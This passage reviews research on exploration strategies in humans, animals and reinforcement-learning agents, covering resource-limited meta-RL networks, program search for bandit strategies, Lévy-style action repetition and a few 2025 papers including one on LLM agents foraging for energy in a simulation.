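Researchers can also have a computer search for good strategies and then check whether people use them. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, started with RL², one of the meta-reinforcement learning methods that Norman and Clune tested. If training on many bandit problems works perfectly, an RL² network follows the best policy, but people don't. Binz and Schulz therefore limited how much information the network's weights could hold.

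Under a tight limit, the networks chose noisily based on average reward, much like softmax. Under a looser limit they behaved more like Thompson sampling, and under the loosest they also gave a little extra weight to uncertainty. Nobody had programmed these rules into them. Binz and Schulz then compared the networks with 44 people who each played 20 games of ten choices. The networks described 32 of them better than any of the standard rules did. Overall, the improvement over the best standard model was small per choice, equivalent to raising the predicted probability of what people did by about 3%.

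The same networks reproduced group differences. With a tight limit, they kept choosing losing options in a gambling task, as patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex do. With a looser limit, they showed the increase in directed exploration seen during adolescence. But the patients faced only one gambling problem, so Binz and Schulz had to invent a range of similar problems for training, and the result depends partly on that choice. The limit is also a property of a network's weights and doesn't correspond to anything measured in a patient. Binz and colleagues distinguish between using this kind of training to build models and using it to study how people become better learners. A good fit supports the first use but is little evidence about the second.

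Short programs are easier to interpret than networks. Correa, Griffiths and Daw (2024), in *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, built programs from simple operations such as adding, comparing and "if", and changed them at random. Their search favoured programs that were short and earned a lot. In a bandit with 20 choices, it found win-stay, lose-shift and a more successful program that gives an arm a point whenever that arm wins or the other one loses. When payoffs changed over time, some programs switched between exploring and exploiting states.

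For the Horizon Task, the search found a program that adds up each machine's rewards and chooses by the softmax rule. Suppose the totals are 120 and 100, and the program multiplies the difference by 0.05. It then picks the leading machine 73% of the time. If that machine pays 60 on each of the next two choices, the difference grows to 140 and the program picks it 99.9% of the time. Like people, the program chooses less randomly as a game goes on, and it does so because the totals grow, without a separate schedule for reducing randomness. Also like people, it makes a more random first free choice in long games than in short ones, because the totals have longer to grow and a smaller multiplier is enough.

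This resemblance is more informative than an ordinary fit, because the search never used human choices. Still, Correa and colleagues chose the building blocks and decided which program to compare with people. Because their program uses totals instead of averages, it increasingly favours whichever machine it has played most, even a poor one. That could be one source of the inertia Hudja and Woods found in their students, but testing this would take a separate experiment.

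### Animal search patterns in machines

Agents that copy animals' search patterns have sometimes beaten standard methods. The clearest result is in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020), where an agent repeats each random action for a random number of steps so that it gets further from its usual path. The agent did better than ordinary epsilon-greedy with many distributions for the number of steps, and especially well with those modelled on animal foraging. Since many distributions helped, much of the benefit probably came from repeating actions rather than from the Lévy formula used to model foraging.

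*Leveraging Temporally Extended Behavior Sharing for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops the idea for agents that learn several tasks at once. The agent draws a duration c, and the chance that c is greater than x is

(1 + x)^(−α).

When α is 1, half of the draws are 1 or less, and on those the agent follows its policy for the current task. Otherwise, it takes an action from one of several policies, including those for other tasks, and repeats it for c steps. Very long repeats are then about as common as very long moves in the earlier Lévy walk example. The method adjusts α during training, so the amount of exploration can differ between tasks. Because the agent gets both long repeats and actions from shared policies, a higher score alone can't show that the animal-like durations helped. That would require testing other durations with the same shared policies.

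Other work from 2025 leaves the question open. DreamerV2 beat two standard algorithms at patch foraging, but it was an existing algorithm that used no search rule taken from animals. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025) tests whether agents trained only to exploit will still explore if tasks recur, the agents can remember, and later rewards count. Its stated aim is to perform competitively with standard methods, not to beat them.

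*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) proposes a stopping rule from memory search as part of a theory of how language models could reason. The searcher continues as long as the expected value of going on exceeds the cost of another step. The calculation is valid for any searcher that can estimate its chance of success, so a developer would have to check whether the model can do that before using the rule.

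*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) likens the behavior of agents controlled by language models to area-restricted search in animals, but this is only an analogy. The agents had to find energy in a simulated landscape, and they made more long moves than agents moving at random. The number of long moves doesn't show whether the agents searched near where they had found energy. A better test would compare their moves just after a find with their moves after a long time without one.
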